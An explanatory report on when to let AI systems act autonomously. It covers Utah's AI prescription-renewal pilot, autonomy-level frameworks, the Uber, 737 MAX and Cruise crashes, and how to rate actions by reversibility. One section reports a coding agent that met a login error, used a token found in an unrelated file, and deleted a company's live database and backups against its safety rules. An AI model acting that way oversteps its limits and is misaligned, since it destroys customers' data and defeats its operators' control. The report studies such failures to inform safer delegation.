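# When to let an AI system act on its own: explanation, recovery from surprises and coordination with people

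## What it means to give an AI system authority to act

An AI system has operational authority when someone has permitted it to carry out a defined class of actions without a person approving each one. An advisory system only makes recommendations, and a person decides and acts. A navigation app that proposes a route is advisory, while an autopilot holding an altitude, a driverless taxi and a program that pays a company's invoices each have operational authority over some actions. The grant is the recorded decision that gives the system this permission. It specifies which actions the system may take, under which conditions, within which limits and until when, and who answers for the results.

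Many of the systems now being considered for authority to act are AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system, built around one or more AI models, that operates and takes actions in an environment. The environment might be a web browser, a code repository or a pharmacy network, and engineers call the software through which the model acts on it "tools". A language model that drafts a letter to a pharmacy only produces text for somebody to use, but it becomes an agent if engineers connect it to the pharmacy network and give it a command for sending orders.

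### One task, done three ways

Prescription renewal is a good example because Utah has tried delegating it to an AI system. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health chatbot. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title. They cover renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, from an initial list of 192. They exclude new prescriptions, changes to treatment and controlled substances. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software checks for a more recent prescription and then determines whether a renewal is appropriate.

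If the parties had wanted an adviser, the software would have recommended "renew for 90 days" to a doctor, who would have decided whether to write the order. A mistake by the software would then reach the patient only if the doctor adopted it, and the doctor would be responsible for it, much as for a dose copied from a faulty reference book.

Utah's pilot instead began by requiring approval. The software prepared each prescription renewal, and a licensed physician reviewed it before it went to the pharmacy. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that doctors were still in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". The doctor can veto an error before anyone acts on it, but the job has shrunk from making a decision to checking one, using information that the software gathered.

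When the system acts alone, the order goes straight to the pharmacist. Only the pharmacist and the patient can still stop a mistake. The pharmacist sees a label marking the order as AI-generated and can refer it to a company doctor, and the patient can ask for a human at any point. The software also has rules for referring difficult cases. Company doctors still review the decisions, but only afterwards, at first all of them and later a sample. A doctor who reviews an order a week later can find an error after the patient has already taken the medicine. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that review under such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

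It is less clear who is responsible for the order, because a physician's name stays on it but no longer identifies who made the decision. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system", so a doctor can count as having approved an order that no doctor saw. On the same page, the office says the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a provider who is only the named prescriber, relies on the AI and never deals directly with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the company must insure itself against AI-related malpractice or cover the cost from its own funds.

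The distinction between approval and action also explains why the two sides in Utah talked past each other. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for immediate suspension, arguing that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill. That was true of the approval phase, but the board's medical concern applies most strongly to the later phase, when the doctor reviews the refill only after the drug has gone out.

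Announcements blur the difference further. In a January news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce introduced Doctronic as the first AI "to legally prescribe routine refills". Six months later, Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that human doctors were still reviewing every order. Anyone judging a grant of authority needs to find out which arrangement is in use.

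### Capability, access, autonomy and authority

People in these debates confuse four properties. Capability means that the system can do the task. Access means that it has the credentials and connections the task requires. Autonomy means that it works without help, and authority means that someone entitled to permit the work has done so. A working arrangement usually has all four, which is why people confuse them, but each can exist without the others.

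Before the agreement, Doctronic had, at most, capability. Its application cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, co-written by the company's founders, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan aligned in 99.2%. The study is indirect evidence at best, because urgent care is a different job from refills. Even perfect evidence would not have entitled the software to send an order, since state and federal laws, as Perrone notes, reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah had to set its own rules aside to let the software do so.

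As an example of access alone, suppose a contractor connected a test program to a pharmacy network with a doctor's login and then forgot about it. The program cannot judge whether a prescription should be renewed, does nothing until someone runs it, and has nobody's permission to prescribe. The network would still accept an order from it, because a login check only establishes whose credentials are in use, not what anyone agreed to.

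Feng and colleagues give an example of an autonomous agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of sums without help or supervision. However, it could not assess a patient or contact a pharmacy, and it has no permission to do either.

Authority to act can exist before any live system uses it. The parties signed in late October 2025, and the 12-month term began at signature, but the service did not launch until January. Authority can also change while the software stays the same. The office later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list, but this did not change how well the software could handle either drug.

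An AI system can also have permission to act without access to all the relevant information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's health record. Under the original terms, the software used a photograph, prescription data and the patient's answers.

The engineering term "authorised power" is close in meaning to operational authority. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), a paper on teams of people and machines, uses it for the range of actions that one component of a system may take without referring to the component above it, "no other actions being allowed". A grant written this way forbids anything it doesn't list, whereas a system limited only by its credentials can do anything those credentials give it access to do.

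### From ten levels to five roles

Attempts to put these arrangements on a scale go back to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working at MIT on remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. In the version that later authors usually reproduce, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the person. The computer therefore stops needing approval to act between levels five and six, in the middle of the scale.

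A single number turned out to be too coarse to describe how much authority a system has. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. Doctronic's opening phase fits their scheme well, since the software gathers and analyses information and proposes an action, while a person controls the last step.

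SAE International, an engineering society, published its levels of driving automation in 2014, numbered from 0 to 5. The levels differ in who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong, and in what conditions the arrangement holds. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in stated conditions, but a person must take over on request. A level 4 car is also limited to certain conditions, but if it cannot continue, it must reach a safe state, one that limits harm, without anyone's help. A level 5 car must be able to do this without being limited to certain conditions.

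*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* reports that the English and Scottish Law Commissions, which review the law for their governments, concluded that autonomy levels are legally meaningless. A vehicle is either autonomous or not. If it is, the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system are responsible; otherwise, the driver is. A level describes how work is divided between the driver and the system, but it doesn't settle who is liable when something goes wrong.

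Feng and colleagues built their scale around the user's role. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and environment, would handle the same request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States with the user in each of five roles.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code on demand | Plans the work and controls it throughout |
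| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and the agent's work, or takes over a step |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, consulting the user on direction and sources | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes, perhaps with no means of taking over |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs sign-off | Supplies a password, confirms or refuses |
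| Observer | Produces the whole report without input | Reads the activity log and, in an emergency, switches the agent off |

Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult the user before every action, and a less capable agent can do a simple, well-defined job unattended. They don't think more autonomy makes an agent better, and they say the risks of the observer arrangement may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions, such as a sealed test environment or a task so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

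The claim is right that developers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability, which rebuts the common excuse that a system acts alone because it has become good enough to. But the two are not fully separate. A rule that the agent must stop at every login screen works with almost any agent, whereas a rule that it must stop before anything consequential works only if the agent can tell what is consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open question. Their proposed test also depends on capability. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds help each round until the agent passes a set threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. A weak agent designed to run unattended would fail alone and be rated less autonomous than its design.

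The five roles in Feng and colleagues' scheme describe how far someone can intervene, but not whether they have the authority to. The scheme defines the user as whoever makes the request, and that user may be another AI system. In Utah, the patient makes the request and a doctor approves it.

### Why ordinary competence is not enough

A doctor who signs a prescription renewal can tell a colleague why, will often notice when a case is odd, and can call the pharmacist. A system that acts without the doctor has to meet three conditions. It must be able to justify its actions by naming the factors that actually produced them. It must recover from surprises, meaning situations its designers did not anticipate, by continuing safely or reaching a safe state. And it must coordinate with the people around it, giving them the right information, and the task itself when necessary, in time for them to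 do something useful.

Doctronic's early results are an example of competence on ordinary cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed 91% of the time. When it declined, doctors agreed with it in 69% of clinical escalations and called the rest overly cautious. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. These are decent figures, but the sample was small and the company's own doctors reviewed it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, had raised the lack of an independent evaluation in an analysis summarised in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun one.

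Matching the doctors' decisions doesn't show how the software reached its own. Most renewals are appropriate, so a program that approved every request would score well. If the reviewed escalations are representative of all the refusals, such a program would have matched the doctors in about 74% of cases, compared with roughly 85% for Doctronic. Most of Doctronic's score could therefore be achieved without any information about the patient. The agreement requires a log of every decision point, which helps an investigator, but the logged reasons may not be the ones that produced the result. Whether they are is a question for the study of explainable agency.

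Surprises are rare in ordinary cases, so a clean record there is weak evidence that a system can recover from them. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but also that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm "to typical users". Both findings can be correct, since the vulnerabilities concern hostile users, who are the easiest surprise for designers to foresee.

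Stopping is not always safe either. The drug list includes apixaban, a blood thinner that protects people with an irregular heartbeat against stroke. If the software receives a confusing answer and issues nothing, the patient may run out of the drug. The agreement provides for referral to a doctor, which is a safe state only if a doctor picks up the case before that happens.

The approval phase provides the least evidence about coordination. Its benchmarks are the AI's approval rate, its agreement with physicians and the technical success of sending the prescription. The rate at which pharmacists refer AI renewals back to a doctor becomes a benchmark only in the next phase, when the pharmacist is already the first professional to see the order.

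## How automated systems fail when they do not understand the situation

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, offers an explanation for why systems that do well on ordinary cases can fail badly on unusual ones. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) divides the reasoning behind a complex task, whether a person or a computer performs it, into four levels: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. She took the first three from a 1983 paper by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and added expertise as the highest level.

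In her driving examples, keeping a car between the lane lines is a skill, which becomes automatic with practice. Stopping at a stop sign means recognising the sign and following a stored rule. If a bush covers half the sign, the driver uses knowledge of how roads work to infer that it is a stop sign. Expertise is needed in situations such as a junction with several contradictory signs, where no set of rules helps and the driver must rely on judgement.

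Uncertainty grows at each level. A car holding its lane on a clear road has all the information it needs, whereas a driver facing contradictory signs may not know which facts are missing. People cope by building a picture from their senses, which psychologists call bottom-up reasoning, and filling the gaps from expectation and experience, which is top-down reasoning. A driver who sees half a lane marking under snow infers where the rest of it runs. Cummings argued that machine learning does only bottom-up reasoning, so it performs well on skills, fairly well on rules and badly above that. Engineers usually respond to a failure by collecting more examples of it, which she considered futile because new cases keep arising.

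One of her cases is a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas. A lorry ahead of it backed up slowly, and the lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this, and the two collided. The example is slightly awkward because the shuttle also could not reverse, so it could have done little even if it had understood the situation perfectly.

That paper is now dated, but Cummings has kept its scheme and extended it to newer systems. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, her position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, denies that generative AI reaches the knowledge or expertise levels. Much of her evidence came from GPT-4, which in one experiment produced successful plans in only about 12% of attempts without substantial human help. Those results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which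 do research mathematics. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026), published in February, repeats the claim and adds that no company operates a truly self-driving car, because every fleet depends on remote staff. By September, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she was stressing that language models are unpredictable because they give different answers to the same question. This objection has held up better because it doesn't depend on the models being weak.

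### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

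| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What it assumed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, by radar | Not in the car's path | Carried on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, by lidar (laser ranging) | Standing still | Carried on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then by turns a vehicle and an unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane | Carried on |
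| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane | Carried on |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in its lane | Standing still | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in its lane | On a collision course | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | The same | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time and tracked her until the crash, but the software misinterpreted the data. Whenever it changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily sideways into the car's lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

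A second design choice used up the remaining time. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

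A person would have noticed someone crossing the road. When police restaged the scene at night, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The test car was going 44 mph when it first detected the woman, and at that speed it would take nearly ten seconds to cover that distance. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so 637 feet is a generous estimate, but the NTSB also found that the operator had a clear line of sight for at least the last 5.6 seconds. A driver can slow down for something ahead without first deciding whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian.

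The operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a small set of rules in the 737 MAX's flight-control software, with no machine learning. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose when the wing met the air at a steep angle. If a sensor reported too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down. It did this without asking the pilots, so it had operational authority within its narrow task.

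On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, in its final report of 2019, traced the error to a badly calibrated replacement part. The aircraft had a second sensor on the right, but MCAS, an automated flight control system, used only one at a time. It responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down. When the captain trimmed the nose back up, MCAS paused for five seconds and started again, because the reading was still high. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 more people died.

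Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors would have shown that something was wrong. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read almost 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one read about 15. No airliner climbs at 75 degrees to the oncoming air. The captain's repeated corrections on the Lion Air flight were also evidence that the aircraft was not stalling, but MCAS had no way to use them.

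Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within seconds, but it left MCAS out of their manuals. The pilots also had to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed readings. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight did recover, by switching off the electric trim, and landed safely.

Cummings described the 737 MAX as immature software inside a mature airframe. On NASA's nine-step scale of technology readiness, she rated the aircraft nine because versions of the 737 had flown for over fifty years. She rated its new control software, MCAS, five or six, and argued that the combination was only as ready as its least ready part. This explains the MCAS failures better than a lack of top-down reasoning does. Boeing's eventual fix made the software compare both angle-of-attack sensors, act only once each time the angle rose, and never push the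 nose down harder than the pilots could pull it up.

MCAS also complicates her more recent warnings about unpredictability, because it would have done the same thing every time for the same input.

### The Cruise car in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove off with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a review by its lawyers and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws on both to build a combined timeline.

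A self-driving taxi had been tracking a woman for about 30 seconds when she stepped into the crosswalk ahead of it. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, its software predicted that she and a Nissan could collide. But the planning software only checked for conflicts with the taxi's own route, so it did not use that prediction. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, in view of the taxi's cameras. The taxi kept its speed for about a second and then gently accelerated. It began to brake a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

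By then her body was mostly hidden from the lidar sensors, with only a raised leg in view, so the collision software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. After a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane to get clear of traffic. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error it did not detect this. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, it moved off again and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

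Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact with the pedestrian, but Koopman points out that the car could have avoided it by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. Both accounts agree that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have got out to look. Her legs were visible on a side camera throughout. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over.

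Cummings uses this crash as her main example and overstates it. She writes that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead. In Koopman's timeline, the car predicted at that point only that the woman would cross its lane, and the collision warning came 0.41 seconds before impact. Cummings also says that the software "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory. Losing track of her position did matter, since it led the software to misidentify the type of impact. But Exponent found that the failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian did not contribute to the second movement, because the software would have responded the same way to any object that wasn't a vehicle. Forgetting is also not inherent in such systems, as Uber changed its software after the Tempe crash to keep an object's history when the classification changes.

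### The agent that deleted a company's database, 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, gave a routine task to a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes what happened next, based partly on an interview with Crane.

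The agent's login details did not work, so it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do this, it used a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. The token gave full access to Railway's interface, including permission to delete volumes. The agent sent a delete command for a volume that had the same name in staging and in production, the live system, and Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation. Nine seconds later, the live database and its backups were gone, and the rental firms had lost their reservation records. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway later helped recover the data and added safeguards.

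The agent's assumptions are harder to establish than its actions. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, who posts on X as lifeof_jer, reported that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. *Cursor AI Deletes PocketOS Production Database in 9 Seconds*, a second-hand summary, adds that the agent said it had not checked which environment it was about to change, despite an instruction never to guess. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the agent's commands fit this explanation. The agent apparently treated the volume as part of the test system.

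A careful engineer would have noticed that deleting storage is an odd way to fix a login problem, and that a token in an unrelated file was probably there for something else. The engineer would also have checked which system the volume belonged to. But people make this mistake too. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab, working late to repair a database, deleted the data on the live server, thinking it was the secondary one.

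### Missing reasoning, or something else?

The investigations into these failures point to much simpler remedies than waiting for systems that can reason about context. This suggests that a lack of such reasoning did not cause the failures.

| Case | Source of the false assumption | What let it cause harm | A simpler safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Software that discarded an object's history | Suppressed braking, an inattentive operator, weak oversight | Leave the Volvo's own emergency braking on |
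| 737 MAX | A faulty sensor | Reliance on one sensor, repeated commands, pilots who had not been told | Compare both sensors |
| Cruise | Hidden lidar view and a map error | Permission to move after a collision without asking anyone | Stay still until remote staff have looked |
| PocketOS | An unchecked guess about the environment | A token with excessive access and no confirmation step | Issue tokens that cannot delete live data |

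The Volvo in the Uber crash came from the factory with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was in control, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a reduction that large is hard to dismiss. The factory system understood jaywalking no better than Uber's did, but it braked for things in front of the car.

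Cummings has a good reply: all of these safeguards are obvious afterwards. Each prevents one known failure, and her argument is about the failures nobody has found yet. Someone who could reason about the scene would not have needed separate rules for a person crossing away from a crosswalk or a person under the car. That seems to explain why such systems meet so many surprises, but it does not explain why the surprises did so much damage. In all four cases, people had left the system free to continue, or to take a drastic step, when its picture of the situation was wrong. Whoever grants a system authority to act can do something about that today, even though they can't do much about how well machines reason.

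PocketOS is the hardest case for Cummings's diagnosis. Her 2025 paper describes knowledge-based reasoning as the ability to form and carry out plans towards a goal without help, typically under high uncertainty. The agent did this when it met an obstacle that its instructions did not cover. It devised a way around the obstacle, searched for the means and wrote a working command. If this was only an imitation of reasoning, the scheme no longer predicts much, since the imitation produced a plan that worked. However, the plan rested on a false premise, which the agent did not check before doing something irreversible.

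The failures of a system that cannot reason and one that reasons confidently from a false assumption can look alike from outside, but they call for different precautions. No instructions could have made MCAS question its sensor, so only a redesign or a tighter limit on its power would have helped. A reasoning agent can check its assumptions, and might do so if its developers require it before every deletion. It can also fail to check, and Crane says the agent deleted the database even though he had configured explicit safety rules. A reasoning agent can also find ways around obstacles that would stop simpler software. An ordinary script would have printed an error and stopped at the credential mismatch, but the agent found a token that, according to *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the company had not realised could be used for the deletion.

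Systems other than language models also make confident errors of this kind. Cummings gives an example in her IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its lidar had measured the bus correctly, but the software rejected the measurement in favour of a prediction based on the dimensions of an ordinary bus. In her terms, the prediction was a kind of top-down expectation, and it was wrong. Adding more top-down reasoning will therefore not fix the problem unless the system also revises its expectations when the evidence contradicts them.

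In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that a machine that carries out its instructions literally can satisfy them in a way that nobody wanted. He compared automatic machines to the charm in "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a couple's wish for £200 by having their son killed at work, so that they receive the money as compensation. The Cruise car fits this warning closely, because it followed a sensible rule about clearing the road after a minor collision when there was a woman underneath it. PocketOS fits less well, because the agent broke its instructions. But Crane had only nine seconds to intervene, and Wiener also warned that machines may act too fast for people to gather the information they need to do so.

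### Crash rates and rare situations

Four disasters prove little about how often such systems fail. Estimating that requires crash rates, which are much more favorable to driverless cars than Cummings's assessment is.

Her own figures come from crashes in California in 2023. In half of them, another vehicle ran into the back of a driverless car, which she attributes to the car braking for an obstacle that may not have existed. Another 33% followed an unexpected action by somebody else, as in the Cruise case. Missed detections made up 10% and planning mistakes 7%, and she says developers had anticipated only these two categories. She notes that human drivers are struck from behind in only about 30% of their crashes. But these figures are shares of crashes, so they don't show how often each kind of crash happens per mile. If a car avoids most of the collisions that a human driver would cause,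 collisions in which someone else hits it will make up a larger share of its crashes, even if their number stays the same.

In a 2025 study in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo compared its cars' crash rates with human crash rates for similar vehicles, roads and places. The study covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without anyone behind the wheel up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. They did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven crash types examined, including rear-end collisions. In an earlier comparison by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles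 and human drivers had 2.8.

The researchers work for the company they assessed, which also supplied the mileage figures. Their benchmark for human drivers depends on estimates of how many crashes go unreported. The results apply to one company's cars, in a few American cities and mostly on ordinary streets. The sample is also too small to compare deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected over that distance even with human drivers. Still, differences of 80% or 90% are too large for these weaknesses to explain entirely.

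Good averages answer much of the objection about rare situations, because whatever strange things happened in those 56.7 million miles are already in the total. People also handle rare situations badly, and they cause many crashes in common ones by driving drunk, tired or distracted. If a fleet injures far fewer people overall, keeping it off the road because its remaining failures look inhuman would mean accepting more injuries.

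A good average safety record is weaker evidence about failures too rare to have shown up yet. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before the 2023 crash, the first in which one injured a pedestrian, so their record on pedestrian injuries would have looked excellent until then. Rare failures are also less independent in a fleet than among human drivers, because every car running the same software shares its faults. Waymo had to recall its whole fleet because the cars kept driving around stopped school buses, and its cars came to a halt across San Francisco during a single power cut. Outside driving, there is often no average to consult. For example, nobody publishes how often coding agents destroy databases relative to the number of tasks they complete.

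The low crash rates of self-driving cars were achieved by the cars together with the people who support them. They are good evidence for letting that arrangement continue on the same roads, but much weaker evidence for running the same software with fewer staff. Cummings goes further and argues that claims of AI being a better driver than people are false, because all self-driving is human-assisted. That goes too far, since remote staff don't steer the cars from moment to moment, and in the Cruise case they got involved too late to prevent anything.

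## Deciding which actions to delegate and writing down the limits

A grant of authority limits the damage from a wrong assumption only if someone has decided beforehand what the AI system may do. Deciding this takes six steps: listing the actions separately, rating each one, asking whether the job needs an agent at all, setting limits, naming who answers for the result, and setting an expiry date. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that although these choices are basic system requirements, developers tend to bury them in prompts and software settings.

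### Listing and rating the actions

Suppose a company wants software to pay its invoices. This involves several actions, and some mistakes cost far more than others.

| Action | Severity of a mistake | Reversibility | Time available | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Low | Full, until someone pays | Days | Easy: compare two documents |
| Pay a known supplier $200 | Low | Partial: ask for a refund | Days | Easy |
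| Pay a known supplier $5,000 | Moderate | Partial: ask for a refund | Days | Easy |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Poor once money has left | Days | Hard: phone the supplier |

A company that grants authority to "handle invoices" allows the actions in the bottom row as well as those in the top one. Forged emails asking to change a supplier's bank details are a common fraud, and software that acts on one will send all that supplier's later payments to the thief.

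Time matters because a payment due next week can wait for a person. How easily work can be checked determines what kind of supervision the company can afford. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that software can check a mathematical proof, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. They recommend splitting a task until someone can verify the result of each part.

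Before Dayos, a business-software company based in Singapore, let an AI agent answer internal IT requests, it scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The case appears in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and updates to live systems.

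### What makes an action reversible

Dayos rates password resets as fully reversible, which is questionable. An administrator can reset the password again in seconds, but if the agent gave the new password to an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read or sent in the meantime.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts a change as exactly restorable only if the previous state was recorded in full, whoever the agent acts for can already restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. PocketOS recovered its deleted database only with its hosting company's help, so the deletion was not restorable by this standard. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a default policy for each.

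| Class | Meaning | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the system | Act |
| R1 | The user can restore the previous state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further step, such as a refund, makes up for the action at a known cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
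| R4 | Nobody can recall the action or make up for it | Never act alone |

R3 includes all changes to access and credentials, so a password reset would need approval every time. The class addresses the right danger, but that requirement seems too strict for such a routine request. A good identity check would probably protect the user better than an engineer's approval.

Their experiments also show that undoing one change can destroy another. In one test, an agent edited a file, someone else edited a different paragraph, and the researchers' software then restored the saved copy, which removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. A method that merged the versions kept the later work, but when both edits affected the same line, it stopped and left the file for a person to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone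 had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so the undo would have passed a simple comparison. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases deliberately, so the results show how an undo command can fail, but not how often.

People can also disagree about the ratings. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 software tools with AI assistance. Sufi later rated 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, and matched the draft in only 75 cases. Sufi's rating was stricter in 67 of the other 73. A company would benefit from having two people rate each action separately and using the stricter rating until they agree.

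### Whether the job needs an agent

Arora and colleagues propose that a team complete an Agency Justification Record, which has six criteria, before deciding to build an agent. The task should be too open-ended to fix the steps in advance, depend on messy material such as clinical notes, and require action across several systems. The team must also be able to tell whether the work is going well, contain the harm if it is not, and state beforehand how much the agent must improve on the existing method.

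Arora and colleagues' main example is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. One agent coordinates three others, which compare medication records, deal with insurers and appointments, and draft the patient's instructions. The system meets all six criteria, and the hospital commits to a target of at least 20% fewer delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. Without such a target, the hospital could call almost any result a success. A second proposal, for an agent that comments on changes to program code, fails four criteria because the steps are predictable, the material is structured, the agent only needs to read one repository, and the expected gain is small. For this task, they would use a simple prompted model instead.

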